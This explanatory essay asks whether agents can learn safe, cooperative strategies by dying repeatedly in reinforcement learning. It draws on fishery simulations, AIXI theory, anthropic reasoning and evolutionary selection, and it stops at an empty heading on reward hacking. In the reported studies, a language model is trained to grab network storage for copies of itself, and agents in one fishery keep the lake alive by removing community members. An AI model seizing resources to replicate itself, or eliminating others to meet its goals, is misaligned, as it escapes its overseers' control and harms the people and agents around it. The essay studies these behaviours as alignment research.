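# Learning from Repeated Death: Whether an Agent Can Acquire a Sustainable Strategy by Fatal Trial and Error, and What Follows for AI Alignment

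## The question, and what it means for a learning agent to die

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some errors end the trial, as when a video game character walks into lava or a robot falls down the stairs. Suppose an agent (any system that observes, acts and receives feedback) dies whenever it ruins what it depends on. After enough deaths, it might learn to use resources sustainably and to cooperate with whatever else lives in its environment. If this works in a simulated world, perhaps developers could make advanced AI safe without defining good behaviour in advance, by letting unsafe systems fail until only safe ones remain.

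Much hangs on what "die" means here, and on who is still around afterwards.

### One fisher and one lake

Suppose an agent eats only fish from a lake that holds at most 100 tons of them. Every month it decides how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses for good and the agent dies. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) uses these numbers in GovSim, a simulation that tests whether language-model agents can share a resource without destroying it. Its lake has five fishers, and a collapse leaves them with nothing to catch but doesn't kill them. A single fisher that can die is a simpler case to start with.

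An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. One policy for this lake is to take 50 tons a month. The remaining 50 tons double, and the lake is full again. Another policy is to take 60 tons a month. The first catch leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80, and the second leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month the agent tries to take 60 tons, gets only 40, and dies, having caught 160 tons in total. The 50-ton policy passes that total in the fourth month. Taking 50 tons a month is a sustainable strategy, meaning one that can continue indefinitely without destroying what it depends on.

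The reward is the number that the agent learns to increase, in this case the tons it catches. Death need not carry any penalty of its own. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) turns the GovSim fishery into a reinforcement learning problem in which the collapsed lake is a state with no way out and a reward of zero ever after. An agent that dies therefore loses only what it would have caught later, and the size of that loss depends on how heavily later catches count. The usual practice is to multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every month of waiting. Fifty tons a month forever are then worth 50/(1 − γ), while emptying the lake at once is worth 100. The two are equal at γ = ½. Below that, emptying the lake is worth more than restraint, so an agent that does so and dies has made no mistake by its own measure. At γ = 0.9, the value used in *Kant-Q*, restraint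 is worth 500, five times as much as emptying the lake. In this sense, as Piatti and colleagues observe, even a purely selfish agent has to hold back if it maximises long-term reward.

At the start, the agent does not know that fish double or that lakes collapse. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) explains that an agent without prior knowledge or a model of its surroundings will not avoid a disastrous action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the result. So the agent overfishes and dies, which ends the episode (one run from start to finish). The program then performs a reset, refilling the lake and starting a new episode, and the learner keeps what it learned from the failure.

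Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, ran this kind of loop on a simulated fishery, with an agent that had no knowledge of how the fish population grew. The agent learned a policy close to the mathematical optimum. It stopped fishing when the stock fell below a certain level, and set quotas slightly below the optimal ones when the stock was large. Over 100 test runs, its total reward was indistinguishable from the optimal policy's.

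An episode can also end without a death. In Gymnasium, a standard reinforcement learning toolkit, an episode is "terminated" when the task reaches an end state, such as the goal or lava, and "truncated" when something outside the task, typically a time limit, cuts it short, according to the *Env* manual page. In both cases the programmer has to call a reset function before the next episode, but the distinction affects what the agent learns. GovSim runs stop after 12 months, and Bharadwaj and colleagues treat that stop as a reset rather than an end state, so fish still in the lake keep their value. An agent that treated the twelfth month as an end state would do best to catch all the remaining fish that month.

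### Who is left to learn

Death here means the point after which an agent no longer observes or acts. The word does not imply experience or suffering, and death can have almost any cause. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) built a GovSim fishery in which each agent needs seven units of fish a round. An agent that falls short draws on its savings, and if those are not enough, the program retires it permanently. The other agents can also vote to exile it. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report one another for breaking rules, and an agent that loses its place this way earns zero in every later round.

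Whatever the cause, a dead agent cannot apply the lesson of its death. If anything learns from the death, the learner must be something that survives it, such as a training process, a population or a group of people.

The training process survives a reset, as when a video game character dies and the level restarts. The numbers that encode the policy are still in memory, slightly changed. Saunders and colleagues remark that researchers do not care if their agents die millions of times while mastering an Atari game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls these researchers' position "simulator omnipotence". Whoever owns the simulator can produce millions of runs at almost no extra cost.

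Resets occur even where survival is supposed to be the only training signal. In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) gave a language model access to a network of simulated computers and asked it to free up storage space, which it could use for copies of itself or its training data. They kept the attempts that gained space, retrained the model on them, and repeated the cycle. The average space the model took over per run rose from about 3.7 to 17 gigabytes after the first retraining. When the model broke a network beyond use, the program generated a new one, so the model could continue even after destroying its whole environment.

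Restarting is not enough for an agent to learn from its deaths, though. Piatti and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, a small language model, in five runs of each of three scenarios, and in all fifteen the resource was gone after the first month. They were testing finished models and did not train them between runs, so the model retained nothing from earlier collapses.

In a replacement, the individual is gone and a population survives it. Natural selection works this way. Picture a hundred lakes with one fisher on each, and suppose that every fisher has a fixed catch which it never alters. The 60-ton fishers die in the third month. If copies of the survivors then take over the dead fishers' lakes, with fresh stock, the population soon consists of fishers that take 50 tons or less, although no single fisher has changed its habits. (Survival alone does not favour 50 tons over 10, since both fishers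 live.)

This depends on copying. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* says evolution requires replication, variation and selection, and uses companies as an example of what happens without replication. Companies vary, and bankruptcy removes some of them, but a good company cannot clone itself. The essay gives this as the reason the average company seems little more efficient than it was fifty years ago, new technology aside. The fishers also need separate lakes, because if all hundred shared one, the greedy ones would kill the restrained ones along with themselves.

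A death is final if it leaves nobody who could learn from it. When the last members of a species die, for example, no population remains for selection to change. But whether a death is final depends on who counts as a possible learner. A fishing town that destroys its fish stock may never fish again, but the next town along the coast can learn from its mistake. Human extinction would leave no other community to learn from it, and some writers on AI risk argue that a bad enough failure of a powerful AI system would likewise rule out a second attempt.

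A failure that only resets a simulation can be much worse in the real world. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues trained an agent on simulated fish, where a new episode follows every failure, then asked what quotas it would have set for Argentine hake, a real stock that declined markedly between 1986 and 2014. For most of that period, the agent's quotas were well below the actual catch, and it would have closed the fishery as the decline continued. Nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered under those quotas.

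### The argument in five premises

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. To get from repeated death to alignment, the argument needs five premises:

1. Some learner outlives each death and receives its signal.
2. The lesson lasts after the deaths stop.
3. The strategies that avoid death are cooperative.
4. The agent adopts cooperation as an aim, so that it still cooperates when the threat is gone.
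5. The deaths needed are affordable.

Premise 1 requires that something survive the death and that information about the death reach the survivor in a form that changes it. In the Llama-3-8B runs, the model itself survived every collapse intact, but no signal about the collapses reached it.

Premises 2 and 4 separate two things that are often conflated under the word "internalise". Retention means that the agent keeps the strategy after the deaths that taught it have stopped. Adoption as an aim means that the agent follows the strategy for its own sake. Suppose a warden starts restocking the lake every night, so that it cannot collapse, and the agent goes on learning there. With retention, the agent would still take only 50 tons after the warden left. With adoption, it would leave fish for a neighbour even while the warden was there and it could safely take them all. An agent could have either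 without the other. It might remember perfectly that empty lakes are fatal, yet strip the lake on the first day that this stops being true. Or it might come to aim at the neighbour's good and then lose that aim in later training.

Premise 3 is separate because a strategy can be sustainable without being cooperative. A cooperative strategy benefits others but requires the agent to lose or forgo something. The lone fisher who takes 50 tons benefits nobody else. With five fishers, the sustainable catch is 10 tons each. If one takes 20, that fisher gains 10 tons now, but the lake refills only to 80 tons, leaving less for all five.

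Agents can also protect a lake in ways their neighbours would not welcome, such as removing members of the community, and counting only starvation does not reveal this. In the harshest of Rehm's fisheries, the lake's sustainable yield falls to 28 units a round, while five agents need 35. With extended reasoning switched on, the agents reached the end without anyone starving in 11 of 40 runs, all by removing members. In another version, the community began with 100 units in a common treasury. It also succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, but in ten of those it kept all five members.

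For premise 5, the total loss depends on how many deaths the learner needs and how much is lost in each one. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their fishery learners for a million steps each, where a step is one month of fishing. That is routine on a computer, but on a real lake it would take more than 80,000 years, and every collapse along the way would use up a lake.

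## What an agent can learn about its own death

Suppose the lone fisher has one lake and one life, with no reset. It has survived every month it has observed. It can learn a lot about fish from those months, but premise 1 requires it to learn from a death, and the only death that can occur is its own, after which it can't learn anything.

The most exact results on what such an agent can learn are about AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis about how its environment might respond to its actions. It gives simpler hypotheses more weight, halving a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. After every observation, AIXI uses Bayes's rule to shift weight towards the hypotheses that predicted the observation best. It then picks the action with the highest expected future reward.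 No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it is useful as a best case because a shortage of computing power can't explain any failure to learn from its experience.

AIXI is an odd model of a mortal agent, though, because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and doesn't suppose that the game is simulating them. The theory therefore covers death as a permanent end to the agent's observations, but not an injury that leaves the agent alive with damaged judgement, which a real robot could suffer.

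### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives two formal definitions of death and proves that they are equivalent.

One definition uses missing probability. Suppose the fisher's model gives a 70% chance of seeing a full lake next month and a 20% chance of seeing a half-empty one, and there is nothing else it could see. The total is 90%. In ordinary probability theory that would be a mistake, but AIXI's hypotheses can fall short of 100%. Each of them is a program, some programs stop producing output, and no general procedure can weed those out in advance. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 10% as the probability that no observation arrives because the agent is dead. In symbols, the probability of dying after history h and action a is

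L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

where ν is the hypothesis and the sum runs over every observation e the agent could receive.

Under the other definition, an agent dies by entering a death state, which it can never leave and where it always receives the same observation and reward. The collapsed lake in the Kant-Q fishery was such a state, with a reward of zero.

We can turn missing probability into a death state by adding a new observation, "dead", to the fisher's model. This observation takes the missing 10%, so the probabilities add up to 100%. It has a reward of zero and repeats forever once it has occurred. The value of a policy is the sum of all the rewards it might bring, each discounted and multiplied by its probability. The conversion only adds zeros to this sum, so every policy keeps its value, and an agent that maximises value behaves identically in both versions. An agent can therefore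 avoid death without explicitly representing it. The equivalence also means that death has a value of exactly zero for such an agent, even though nobody chose that value.

### When death is the best option

Because death has a built-in value of zero, whether an agent avoids it depends on the sign of the agent's rewards. Martin and colleagues first consider an agent that already knows its true environment and so has nothing to learn. If rewards are never negative and some action has an expected value above zero, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, death has the highest value, so the agent takes a fatal action as soon as one is available.

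In the lake example, subtracting 100 from the reward for each month the agent is alive reverses which policy is best. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking 50 tons a month is originally worth 500, and emptying the lake and dying is worth 100. After the subtraction, restraint brings −50 a month, which is worth −500. Emptying the lake brings 0 in the first month and, because the agent is then dead, 0 in every later month, so the best policy is now to empty the lake and die at once. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best. It does here because the subtraction doesn't apply to the months after death. If the dead agent also lost 100 a month, emptying the lake would be worth −900, and restraint would win by 400, as before.

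A death counts against the policy that caused it only if staying alive was worth more than zero on the agent's own scale. This is a problem for the argument from repeated death, which assumes that dying teaches an agent to avoid dying. A designer who gives a robot a small penalty for every second, to hurry it along, can make staying alive worth less than zero. Martin and colleagues wonder whether designers could use this effect as a safety device, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough to find a way, perhaps before it became dangerous to people. They concede that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

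In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question whether missing probability should be read as a chance of death. A program may stop producing output because it has no further predictions, and they know of no strong argument that this tends to coincide with a chance of death. They generalise AIXI so that a designer can keep the death reading but assign any value, not only zero, to a history that ends. Alternatively, the agent can treat missing probability as ignorance about what comes next and assume the worst possible continuation. If rewards are non-negative and include zero, the worst continuation is zero reward for ever, which gives the same values as the original AIXI. If rewards can be negative, the worst continuation is endless punishment, so the agent no longer treats missing probability as an escape.

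One of their examples shows how much depends on how the agent interprets missing probability. A safe action gives a reward of 1 per step. A perilous action gives 2, but half the time it ends the interaction before giving any reward. The first step's reward is weighted by 1/2, and each later step's weight is half the one before. Always playing safe is worth 1 and always choosing peril is worth 2/3, so an agent that equates missing probability with death plays safe. It would accept an even chance of death at every step if the perilous action's reward were above 3, so it isn't averse to risk as such. If the agent instead treats the missing half as ignorance, it assumes the worst continuation, which still gives 1 per step because that is the smallest reward in this environment. The value of peril then rises to 4/3, and the agent chooses it.

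### Why survival looks like safety

AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate the risk of death from experience. This creates a worse problem than a badly chosen zero point on the reward scale.

For every hypothesis that includes a chance of death, there is a harmless hypothesis that predicts the same observations in the same proportions. The fisher's model gives a 70% chance of a full lake, a 20% chance of a half-empty one, and a 10% chance of death. Scaling the first two figures up until they total 100% produces a harmless model with chances of about 78% and 22%. This model gives each observation a higher probability than the deadly model does, so Bayes's rule shifts belief towards it whether the fisher sees a full lake or a half-empty one. Only the fisher's death would favour the deadly model, and the fisher can't update after dying.

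Martin and colleagues prove that the weight of the deadly hypothesis relative to its twin never rises, and falls every time the agent survives a risk. They also prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true risk. With a constant risk per step, almost every agent dies long before its estimate gets near zero, so the theorem describes the beliefs of an ever smaller group of survivors.

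A simple case shows how fast this happens. An agent thinks its world is equally likely to be safe or to have a 10% chance of killing it at each step, and the two kinds of world are otherwise indistinguishable. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the deadly world by 0.9. After 20 steps, the odds are 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12 to 1, which is a probability of about 11%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 such agents that are actually in the deadly world.

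| Steps survived | Agents still alive | Probability each gives the deadly world | Risk each expects at the next step | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 349 | 26% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 20 | 122 | 11% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 10% |

After 20 steps, all 122 survivors are wrongly reassured, and only the 878 agents that died received decisive evidence of the danger. Still, none of the survivors has reasoned badly. If another 1,000 agents start in the safe world, there are 1,122 survivors altogether after 20 steps, of whom 122, or 11%, are in the deadly world. A survivor that can't tell which world it is in is therefore right to assign an 11% probability to being in the deadly one.

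The theorem covers only the actions that the agent takes. Martin and colleagues imagine an AIXI agent that always takes a safe action and never takes a second one, which amounts to jumping off a cliff. A world with a deadly cliff and a world with a harmless one look identical from the safe path, so the agent's observations don't change their relative probability, and it can continue to believe that the cliff would kill it. It expects to live forever without concluding that it is immortal. An agent would become sure of its immortality only by taking deadly risks and surviving them.

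AIXI avoids the cliff because it began with some weight on the hypothesis that the cliff kills, and nothing it has done since would shift that weight. An agent whose starting hypotheses included no deadly cliffs would have no reason to stay away from the edge, and one that tests every action to make sure will, in a dangerous enough environment, end up destroyed or incapacitated. A single agent without resets can avoid death, but it cannot have learned to do so by dying, so for such an agent premise 1 fails in a rather strict sense.

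### Whether survivors should correct for their luck

Perhaps the 122 survivors could do better. They know that the dead can't report, so they might distrust a clean record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) recommend a similar correction for humanity in *Anthropic Shadow*. No one could look back on a catastrophe that wiped out humanity, so histories with such a catastrophe lie in what they call the anthropic shadow. They argue that the record of past asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions therefore understates the danger.

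In their simplest model, a huge eruption happens in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives an eruption with probability Q. Among the histories that still contain people, the share with an eruption is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

For P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this comes to 1/11, so the true probability is 5.5 times the estimate from the survivors' history. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates from history for events that would certainly extinguish humanity. They therefore criticise a well-known argument by the physicists Hut and Rees that particle colliders are safe because Earth and the Moon have survived about 4.5 billion years of natural collisions more energetic than any in a laboratory. Ćirković and colleagues reply that if such a collision could destroy everything, nobody would be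 around to observe a less lucky planet.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. Someone who knows P can use the factor of 5.5 to predict what sort of record survivors will tend to have. But a survivor knows the record and is trying to estimate P, and survival is itself evidence for a low P.

For example, suppose a planet's record shows one eruption in eleven periods, its inhabitants have not died out, and Q is 0.1. We can then compare P = 1/2 with P = 1/11.

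- Among planets that survive, a record of one eruption in eleven is about 4 times as likely if P is 1/2. This is the shadow at work.
- Surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if P is 1/11 (39% against 0.14%).
- Together, the evidence favours P = 1/11 by about 72 to 1.

Someone who tossed a coin eleven times and got one head would reach exactly the same 72 to 1 when comparing the same two probabilities for heads. The deadliness of eruptions does not affect the comparison because, once there have been k eruptions, the chance that none of them was fatal is Qᵏ, whatever P may be.

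Thomas also asks whether it matters who observes the record. Suppose Jack lives on Earth and could not have existed if an eruption had been fatal. Jill studies Earth's record from Mars, where there is no such danger, so she has no anthropic shadow to correct for. Yet she and Jack can know all the same facts about Earth's eruptions. Learning "I am Jack" rather than "I am Jill" gives Jack no further evidence about how often volcanoes erupt, so he should trust the record if Jill should.

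The obvious objection is survivorship bias. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from the fact that none of them died young. But if the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all ten had reached a hundred, that would be good evidence for the diet. Thomas thinks Jack's position is closer to this second case, because nobody searched the planets for one with a clean record and then gave it to Jack.

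A defender of the anthropic shadow can still argue for restricting the group of observers Jack could have been. In the discussion below the essay *SSA rejects anthropic shadow too*, commenters imagine 100 planets that each go through a cold war. The war destroys 99 of them in a dangerous universe and 10 in a safer one. Suppose all inhabited planets have equal populations, and an observer reasons as if it were picked at random from everyone who lives before or after the war. Its chance of finding itself after the war is 1 in 101 in the dangerous universe and 90 in 190 in the safer one, so finding itself there is strong evidence for the safer one. If it counts only people who live after the war, the chance is 100% in both universes, so it learns nothing from having survived, and the shadow returns. The essay's author calls this an odd choice of group, and it does seem chosen to produce that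 result. The author also points out that it treats similar wars differently, because the observer would learn nothing from surviving this war but would by default count surviving a later one as evidence.

An older method, from Tegmark and Bostrom's *How Unlikely Is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), tries to avoid the dispute by bounding the rate of cosmic disasters without counting survival as evidence. It relies instead on the fact that Earth formed late. If planet-destroying events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early. By Thomas's account, this method puts the typical interval between such events at 2.5 billion years or more, at 95% confidence, while the straightforward calculation from survival gives 4.5 billion. So even for anyone still worried about the anthropic shadow, the correction here is less than a factor of two.

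Thomas's argument is stronger, at least in models as simple as these. A survivor of 20 steps that ignored its survival would still give a 50% probability to being in the deadly world, and a bookmaker who knew that only 122 of the 1,122 survivors were there could profit by betting against it. But this doesn't support premise 1, because Thomas shows that survivors' estimates are right on average, and the 122 in the deadly world are still wrong.

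### What the agent can learn without dying

A near miss differs from plain survival because it can raise the estimate. If some eruptions spare observers, they can count them, and over a long record the count approaches the true frequency. It is harder to learn how deadly an eruption is. Ćirković and colleagues extend their model to a series of possible disasters, with frequency and deadliness both unknown and every value equally likely at the start. With no disasters on record, the average estimate of deadliness is 1/2. After k survived disasters it is 1/(k + 2), or 1/7 after five. From the count alone, estimates of deadliness can only fall, for the same reason as AIXI's.

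An agent can revise its estimate of deadliness upwards only by looking at how it survived. The supereruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago counts as one survived disaster, but Ćirković and colleagues mention that it may have cut humanity to about 1,000 people, which suggests more danger than the count alone. A commenter on *SSA rejects anthropic shadow too* applies the idea to nuclear close calls. A closer look might reveal more safeguards than the public knows about, or that people in charge of missiles usually behave like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming missiles to be a false alarm. Either finding would be a reason to place some trust in the record of avoiding nuclear war, but a string of lucky accidents would not.

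An agent can also work out a danger from its causes. Ćirković and colleagues point out that no one could learn from a complete history of Earth how likely a black hole is to destroy the planet tomorrow. Astronomers can still estimate the risk from what they know about the Sun's neighbourhood, and that knowledge does not depend on Earth having survived. Likewise, a fisher that knows how fish breed and where the stock collapses can calculate, without trying it, that it would die in the third month if it took 60 tons a month.

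A careful fisher that has only ever seen stocks between 50 and 100 tons can't learn from that experience where the stock collapses. It will have learned, correctly, that fish double each month. If it applies that rule to a stock of 4 tons, it will predict 8 tons next month, but the real lake would be dead because 4 tons is below the 5-ton threshold. Either someone has to tell the fisher about the threshold, or it has to see a lake collapse.

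An agent could also see another agent die. Suppose the agent in the earlier example can watch 20 neighbours, each of which runs the same 10% risk per step if the world is deadly. The chance that all 20 survive a single step in a deadly world is 12%, so seeing them all survive one step is as strong evidence of safety as surviving 20 steps itself. The other 88% of the time, at least one neighbour dies, and the agent learns that the world is deadly, which it could never learn from its own survival.

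An observer can learn about a fatal risk from its neighbours only if they face the same risk and their disasters do not also kill it. Ćirković and colleagues look to other galaxies for how often stars explode, and to the Moon for a record of impacts that erosion has barely touched. The lunar record is of limited use, because in 2010 researchers could not date large numbers of craters precisely, and most of the big ones come from an unusual bombardment about four billion years ago. For some disasters there may be no usable neighbours. Five fishers who share a lake all see it collapse in the same month, so none can learn from another's collapse, whereas a fisher with its own lake can watch the next lake collapse and take less from then on.

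## What a population learns when its members die

A fisher can learn by watching a neighboring lake collapse, but a population can improve even if none of its members is watching. Suppose half the fishers follow a careless policy with a 10% risk of death at every step, the other half follow a safe policy, and no fisher changes its policy. After 20 steps, 11% of the survivors are careless, just as 11% of the surviving agents in the earlier example were in the deadly world. If the survivors have offspring that inherit their policies, the next generation will start with 11% careless fishers.

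### Selection as a form of learning

The matching figures are no coincidence. As *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* notes, natural selection and Bayes's rule have the same form. The frequency of a gene plays the part of a prior probability, and differences in survival and reproduction play the part of evidence. If a type makes up a share p of the population, and each member leaves w successors on average (counting itself if it survives), the type's next share is

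p′ = p × w / w̄

where w̄ is the average of w over the whole population. If we read p as the probability of a hypothesis and w as the probability it gave to the latest observation, this is Bayes's rule.

Unlike a lone agent's beliefs, the share of the population following each policy reflects the deaths, because dead fishers are no longer counted. The survivors don't need to know this, since the population learns entirely through which policies remain to be copied. Premise 1 can therefore hold for a population even though it fails for every fisher in it.

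Selection is slow because each death carries so little information. The same essay describes a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Its managers make millions or billions of decisions over the years and get one bit of information about all those decisions combined. If the company fails, the cause might be the wrong accountant, the wrong city, a new regulation or a war. Only comparing many companies can separate these causes, because good decisions will be somewhat more common among the survivors.

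Algorithms that learn more from each failure need far fewer of them. An evolutionary algorithm tries thousands of slightly different neural networks and moves towards the ones that score best, regardless of which actions earned the score. By the essay's figures, a method that also traces the score back to the network's individual settings needs only a third to a tenth as much data. A method that builds a model of its surroundings and plans with it can learn to balance a pole on a moving cart in about ten attempts, while the tracing method can struggle to learn this in 10,000. But this third method requires too much computation on problems much harder than the pole.

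Besides variation, selection needs survivors, accurate copying, and deaths that depend on the trait in question. Without accurate copying, errors will undo whatever the deaths achieved. To illustrate the last condition, the essay contrasts traditional farming, where a bad practice shows up in the harvest, with traditional medicine, where patients recover or die for many reasons besides the treatment. It argues that farmers' methods became fairly good over the centuries, while healers' methods mostly didn't.

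### Why shared disasters favour caution

So far the careless fishers have died one at a time. Now suppose good and bad years are equally common and affect everyone alike. Each member of type A leaves 3 offspring in a good year and 0.2 on average in a bad one, while each member of type B always leaves 1.4. The parents die every year.

A's average is 1.6, which is higher than B's. But populations grow by multiplication, and one good year and one bad year together multiply A by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. A's typical growth factor per year is the square root of 0.6, or about 0.77, so in the long run A shrinks by about 23% a year. This growth factor is called the geometric mean, and biologists have long used it to measure growth in a changing environment. B's geometric mean is 1.4. The table shows how ten years might go for 1,000 members of each type.

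| Good years out of ten | Chance | Type A at the end | Type B at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | fewer than 1 | 28,925 |
| 5 | 25% | 78 | 28,925 |
| 7 | 12% | 17,496 | 28,925 |
| 8 | 4% | 262,440 | 28,925 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 59,049,000 | 28,925 |

A needs at least eight good years to beat B, which has about a 5% chance of happening. Yet A's average over all possible decades is about 110,000, nearly four times B's total. More than half of that average comes from the one decade in 1,024 in which every year is good.

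If A leaves no offspring at all in a bad year, its average is still 1.5, but the first bad year ends the line.

All this depends on A's members having their bad years together. If their bad years were independent, half of them would do well each year, and A would grow by about 60% a year and overtake B. *A Model of the Effect of Uncertainty on the C elegans L2/L2d Decision*, which concerns a developmental choice in a small worm, makes the same distinction. When individuals face independent risks, a decision that might kill one of them can still be a good one if the possible gain is large enough, but when they all face the same risk together, a decision that risks the population's extinction is never optimal, however large the gain.

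A population learns from deaths to avoid losing everyone at once, not necessarily to keep each member alive. If each fisher has a separate lake, selection could favour a policy that kills half the fishers who use it, provided the other half leave enough offspring.

A plant can protect itself against shared disasters by spreading the germination of its seeds over several years. *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (Cohen, 1966) models an annual plant whose seeds either germinate, with a yield that depends on conditions, or lie dormant in the soil, where some die. Rees (1994) describes the simplest case, in which reproduction fails completely in bad years. If all the seeds germinate at once, the population has the highest average growth but goes extinct in the first bad year. It also goes extinct if the seeds never germinate, because they gradually die.

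The best fraction lies in between. Let p be the chance of a good year, Y the number of new seeds from each germinating seed in a good year, and s the share of dormant seeds that survive a year. The germination fraction with the highest geometric mean is then

g = (pY − s) / (Y − s)

as long as this is above zero. For p = 0.5, Y = 10 and s = 0.9, g is 45%. The number of seeds then grows about fivefold in a good year and halves in a bad one, which gives typical growth of 57% a year. With a yield of 100 seeds instead of 10, g rises to 49.5%. As Rees notes, Cohen showed that for large yields the best fraction is roughly the chance of a good year. Selection can thus build an estimate of the risk of drought into a plant's germination rate, although no seed has ever learned anything about the weather.

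Biologists call this bet-hedging, which means accepting lower average success in return for less variable success. According to *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, delayed germination is the classic example, and field studies have clearly demonstrated it in the Sonoran Desert. Cohen's model predicts a link between germination and rainfall, which empirical studies have supported, according to *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito, 2025).

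Their own simulations, however, show that variability can help a declining population last longer. They compared populations with the same geometric mean, about 0.775, which were all heading for extinction. One population's growth factor was either 0.8 or 0.75 each generation, and another's was either 0.5 or 1.2. The more variable population was more likely to survive for 15 generations, because only a variable population can have a run of good years. Chance also matters more in small populations. *Beyond the (geometric) mean* (Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich, 2024) challenges the classical rule that bet-hedging evolves exactly when it has the higher geometric mean. According to Okabe and colleagues, that prediction can reverse in populations of around 100 if the two geometric means differ by only about 0.01.

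Selection can prepare a desert plant for droughts that come every few years, but rarer disasters are a bigger problem for the argument from repeated death. Stearns (2000) points out that if bad years are rare enough, risk-takers can outcompete cautious types for hundreds or thousands of generations. Suppose a reckless type grows by 50% a year and a cautious one by 40%, and a disaster that kills only the reckless comes once in 1,000 years on average. Starting from equal numbers, the reckless outnumber the cautious by almost 1,000 to 1 after a century, and there is a 90% chance that no disaster has happened yet. If the habitat holds only 1,000 individuals, the cautious type will probably be gone before the first disaster, which then kills the whole population.

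### Fast learners shaped by slow ones

Selection can also act on how individuals learn, which lets them adjust much faster than the population does. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having a fast inner level that can be mistaken and a slow outer level, such as death or bankruptcy, that is tied to the result that ultimately matters. For example, a company may guide its decisions by its number of daily users for years, but it eventually has to make a profit to avoid bankruptcy.

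Pain is one of the essay's main examples of this grounding. Animals that ignored their injuries tended to die of them, so selection favoured those that found injury unpleasant. An individual can't learn from its own death, but pain partly solves this problem by giving it an inherited warning that often comes before death. The animal can burn or bruise itself many times and learn from each injury.

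The essay argues that a warning works only if it is unpleasant. The surgeon Paul Brand and his colleagues spent years developing gloves and socks that would warn of heat and pressure when worn by patients who could not feel pain. The patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the researchers added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing, and switched it on again.

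DeepMind trained agents at two levels to play capture the flag in the video game Quake. Each agent learned from points it earned during a match. A slower process compared 30 agents by whether they won and replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones, including changes to how much reward an agent got for each kind of event. Learning from wins alone would have been extremely slow, since each match gives at most one bit of information. But an agent that learned only from points could have scored well while neglecting its team and losing.

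An inner signal can fail by being too strong, as in chronic pain that no longer protects against anything. It can also fail because the world has changed since selection shaped the signal, and then only the outer level can correct it.

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) tested such a change on populations of simulated animals that ate, mated and died. In the runs with learning, all the animals shared one policy, so what one animal learned could outlast it. They received a reward of 1 for each offspring, 0.3 for each unit of food and 0.3 for each coin they picked up, although the coins had no use, and a penalty of 1 for dying early. Ten coins every ten seconds did no harm, but with 50 or more, animals following a fixed policy spent so much time collecting them that the population always died out.

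Bailey first trained the animals with resets, then removed the resets and steadily increased the supply of coins. All 80 populations with fixed rewards died out. Half of these populations kept learning throughout and lasted about 50% longer than the others, but their rewards still drew them to the coins. Even under those rewards, the animals would have earned more by collecting fewer coins and living longer, but they did not learn to do so in time.

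In another set of runs, each mother passed on slightly altered rewards. Her offspring got a higher reward for coins if she had earned more from them than her inherited expectation for her age, and a lower one if she had earned less. This rule contains no information about whether coins are good for the animals. On its own, it would strengthen coin collecting in the families that collected most. But the animals that collected most had fewer offspring, so the average reward for a coin fell from 0.3 to between 0.03 and 0.04. The animals mostly left the coins alone, and 18 of 22 populations survived.

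However, a population must adapt before the damage wipes it out. Bailey also made the coins poisonous, so that they drained energy and hindered reproduction. With a weak poison that became common slowly, 9 of 12 populations survived, but with a stronger poison that became common faster, all 12 died out. More variation did not always help. When Bailey let the animals' bodies evolve along with their rewards, all 12 populations facing the faster increase in ordinary coins died out. Bailey attributes this to harmful variations that reduced the population before the rewards could adjust.

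### Whether survival rules out reward hacking

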